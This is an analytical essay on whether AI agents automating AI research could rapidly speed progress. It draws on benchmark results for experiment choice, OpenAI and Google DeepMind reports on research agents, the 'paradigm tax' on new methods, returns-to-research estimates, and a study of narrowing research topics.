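In his essay for OpenAI, Jakub Pachocki wrote that an "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" was conceivable as soon as 2027. OpenAI's groundbreaking results in mathematics had begun with a single model upgrade, so he thought deep learning research could change just as suddenly. He granted that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does, but said it has a long history of missing simple insights for years.

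Recent work supports him on the last point. Kim and colleagues' best setting for weight decay was 30 times the usual one, and anyone could have tried it earlier. Kaplan's advice on balancing network size and data stood for two years before Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it. A model that could test thousands of such ideas might find many more oversights like these. However, the better weight decay helped only about as much as doubling the amount of text, and nobody knows whether enough small oversights remain to close the several-thousandfold gap between models and people.

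Mowshowitz accepts that a sudden jump could happen in deep learning, but he doubts that lower loss caused the jump in mathematics. If it didn't, a further fall in loss gives little reason to expect the next jump in 2027.

### Checking a proof and testing a training idea

A proof checker can verify a formal proof using little time or compute, so a model can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works. To test a training idea, researchers have to train a model with it, which can take anywhere from minutes on one chip to months on a large cluster.

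The answer is also less certain, because two training runs that differ only in their random starting weights get slightly different scores. If scores typically vary by 1 point from run to run, researchers need about eight runs of each version to tell a 1-point improvement from luck.

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks, five spent writing code and five waiting for experiments. AI agents that made coding instant would only double the project's speed. To speed it up further, they would have to reach the same conclusion with less experimental compute by choosing better experiments.

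*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. Its eight problems covered AI research topics such as fine-tuning and selecting pretraining data. A separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts also took part, with at least two trying each problem under the same conditions, and the best attempt set the standard.

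Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best expert attempt with 2.3 times less compute (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). In the ten-week example, this saving would cut the five weeks of waiting to about two, so the project would take about seven weeks, or about two if the coding were also instant. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

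Improvement in the quality of the models' final solutions has not sped up in the same way. Relative to the experts' results, quality has doubled about every 15 months since 2023. Once a model passes the experts, the efficiency figure measures only how soon it matched them, not how much better its solution gets. The quality a model can eventually reach probably matters more for finding a new kind of learner.

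Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model judge the novelty of 540 final solutions. Most of the more efficient runs combined published techniques, and some altered an existing one. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 72% combined existing techniques, 20% tuned a standard one and 8% altered one. Forty hours on one chip is probably too little for anyone to invent a new kind of learning algorithm, so the test is poor evidence about whether models could.

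Progress on these problems was also easier to measure than in most research. Scoring a solution usually took under ten minutes, whereas someone looking for a better learner first has to work out what to score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54, although a drop of that size on four problems could be chance. The experts had known the scoring method, so the second figure is also slightly unfair to the model. The models also did less to check whether a gain was due to luck. The best experts began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

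Training research would become more like mathematics if models could predict the results of experiments without running them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of guessing the previous score and the highest accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that gap by October 2030, well after Pachocki's date.

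### What agents do inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, reports on real work instead of test problems. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Their success rate depended heavily on the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same research, which the Russian technology site iXBT gives in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

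| Kind of task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train or test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

The 29% matters for the plan to automate research because automated researchers would have to build the environments that train their successors. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better models may not be the only cause of the overall rise.

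People still come up with most of the ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights, and another said their own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. These are a few people's recollections, but they concern pretraining itself, so they are better evidence for Pachocki's forecast than the results in mathematics are.

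OpenAI's researchers still think they are better than the agents at choosing which ideas to test, though one pretraining researcher was not at all sure this advantage would last. *TasteVal* doesn't contradict the researchers' view, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and the models only decided how to approach them.

Agents now do far more work, but progress has sped up little, if at all. The median researcher's agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day in October, 11 times as much as in May. OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, while Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, and the two cover different periods. But much of the design of a model released in October comes from earlier work, so any benefit from that month's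 agents would show up later.

In a survey, 101 OpenAI research staff said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its compute to keep their agents for three months. The question was hypothetical, but the answers suggest that compute is already harder to spare than people. OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as agents remove other limits.

### Google DeepMind's figures

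In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. Its assessment, summarized in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote over three-quarters of the production code, but about 88% of changes still needed work from a person. People were still essential to choose research directions, design experiments and work out why a training run had gone wrong.

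Google DeepMind also tracks its Gemini models with an index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 2026 and by 0.118 after. That is 30% faster, but the difference is not statistically significant. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

About six weeks later, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement had sped up the development of its models and improved their performance, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. Both accounts could be true, because a 30% speed-up would be too small to distinguish from chance in the index, and the company had released newer models since the report. But a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, especially when it comes from the head of a company that competes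 on its rate of progress. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had been more cautious in October, saying the company was "pretty far from the end state" of self-improvement, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*.

### The paradigm tax

Automated researchers would also face a problem that people mostly don't. Today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist at first. Its successors might have only a few papers on the new method to learn from, and today's models learn poorly from so little. When O'Neill and colleagues taught a model by repeating a single statement, it could later answer only 1% of their questions about that statement.

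A system could match human researchers at improving Transformers, invent a better design, and then fall below them again because it would understand the new design less well than the old one. Forethought calls this the paradigm tax. Developers might avoid a promising new method for this reason, which would also slow progress.

AI systems can make up for missing tutorials and worked examples by writing their own. O'Neill and colleagues found that varied examples worked far better than repetition, and SEAL showed that a model can learn to write useful lessons for itself. A system can also keep the papers on a new method in its prompt, where models use new facts much more reliably. Both options take extra compute, and Forethought notes that models often learn less well from AI-written text than from human text.

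The paradigm tax ends once the search succeeds, because a model that learned as efficiently as a person could master a new method from a handful of papers. Until then, it would slow each step that relied on an unfamiliar technique. Forethought would be surprised if the paradigm tax and the human-quality ceiling together more than doubled the time that rapid AI-driven progress would otherwise take. This estimate is a judgment with no measurement behind it, and it excludes limits from compute.

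### Gains that appear only at scale

Compute is a more serious obstacle than the number of researchers, because an AI company could add researchers by running more copies of a model much faster than it could build data centers. Some of the largest past gains, including the Transformer's, also grew with the size of training runs. If the next large gain does too, researchers with a fixed supply of chips would get much less from it.

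Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI uses a number, r, for the returns to research to show how much AI researchers could speed up progress. Doubling all the research done so far makes AI software 2^r times as efficient. In a simple model, more efficient software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, but each doubling also takes twice as much research as the last. If r is 1.2, each doubling allows 2.3 times as many researchers, so the next one takes 13% less time and progress accelerates. If r is 0.6, each doubling allows only 1.5 times as many, so the next one takes 32% longer and progress slows.

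Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought says that if algorithms would improve only half as fast without growing training runs, the true r would be half the estimate, and that this could prevent the acceleration altogether. Ho also expects compute to be a strong limit, but gives roughly a 15% chance that, once AI research is automated, software would become 100,000 times as efficient within a year.

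Small experiments can also mislead researchers about which ideas to pursue. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Researchers might also drop an idea after a small trial when it would have worked on a larger model. RL from human feedback, for example, would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

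This may be less of a problem in a search for sample efficiency than in most pretraining research, because testing for sample efficiency requires a small dataset. The chip time for the March Slowrun entry cost about $1,300, so a thousand trials of that size would cost $1.3 million, which is little for a leading developer. Researchers could screen many candidate algorithms this way and save large runs for the best few. They would still miss any algorithm that works only in a very large network, and such an algorithm may exist if the brain's 100 trillion connections are part of why people learn so efficiently.

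### How success narrows research

A better learner may also take longer to find because so many researchers work on improving the current one. Beichen Lu, Honglin Bao and colleagues looked for this crowding in 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025 (described in Popular AI, 2026, *Study of 7.2 million papers*). They used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly papers were spread over research keywords. It is 0 when every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 when a single keyword gets nearly all of it. The coefficient rose from 0.26 in 2017, the year the Transformer was introduced, to 0.33 in 2025. Of researchers' roughly 919,000 moves between subfields, 54% ended in AI.

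The researchers also counted nouns in the papers' abstracts as a proxy for ideas. They treated a noun as established once it appeared in at least ten papers a year for two years in a row, and as inactive after three years below that level. After AlexNet, the Transformer and large language models, the number of ideas the field could apparently support rose, but each time the number in active use then fell further below it. A plausible reason is that a new approach usually does worse than a mature one on standard tests at first, so it needs patient funders and reviewers.

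Nouns are a crude measure of ideas, because researchers can describe a new method in old words. The rise of the Transformer also coincided with a large increase in money and computing power, which could by itself have made researchers converge. And the data leave out most unpublished work at companies, which may well be developing a new learning algorithm. The study therefore modestly supports Sutskever's complaint that AI is short of ideas, but it can't be used to estimate how long the next breakthrough will take.

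Automated researchers could widen the search because they have no careers to protect and a company can assign thousands of them to unfashionable ideas. But they learned to do research from this same literature, and the better solutions in *TasteVal* mostly recombined ideas already in it. A developer that wanted something different would probably have to ask for it and keep paying for chips while most attempts failed.
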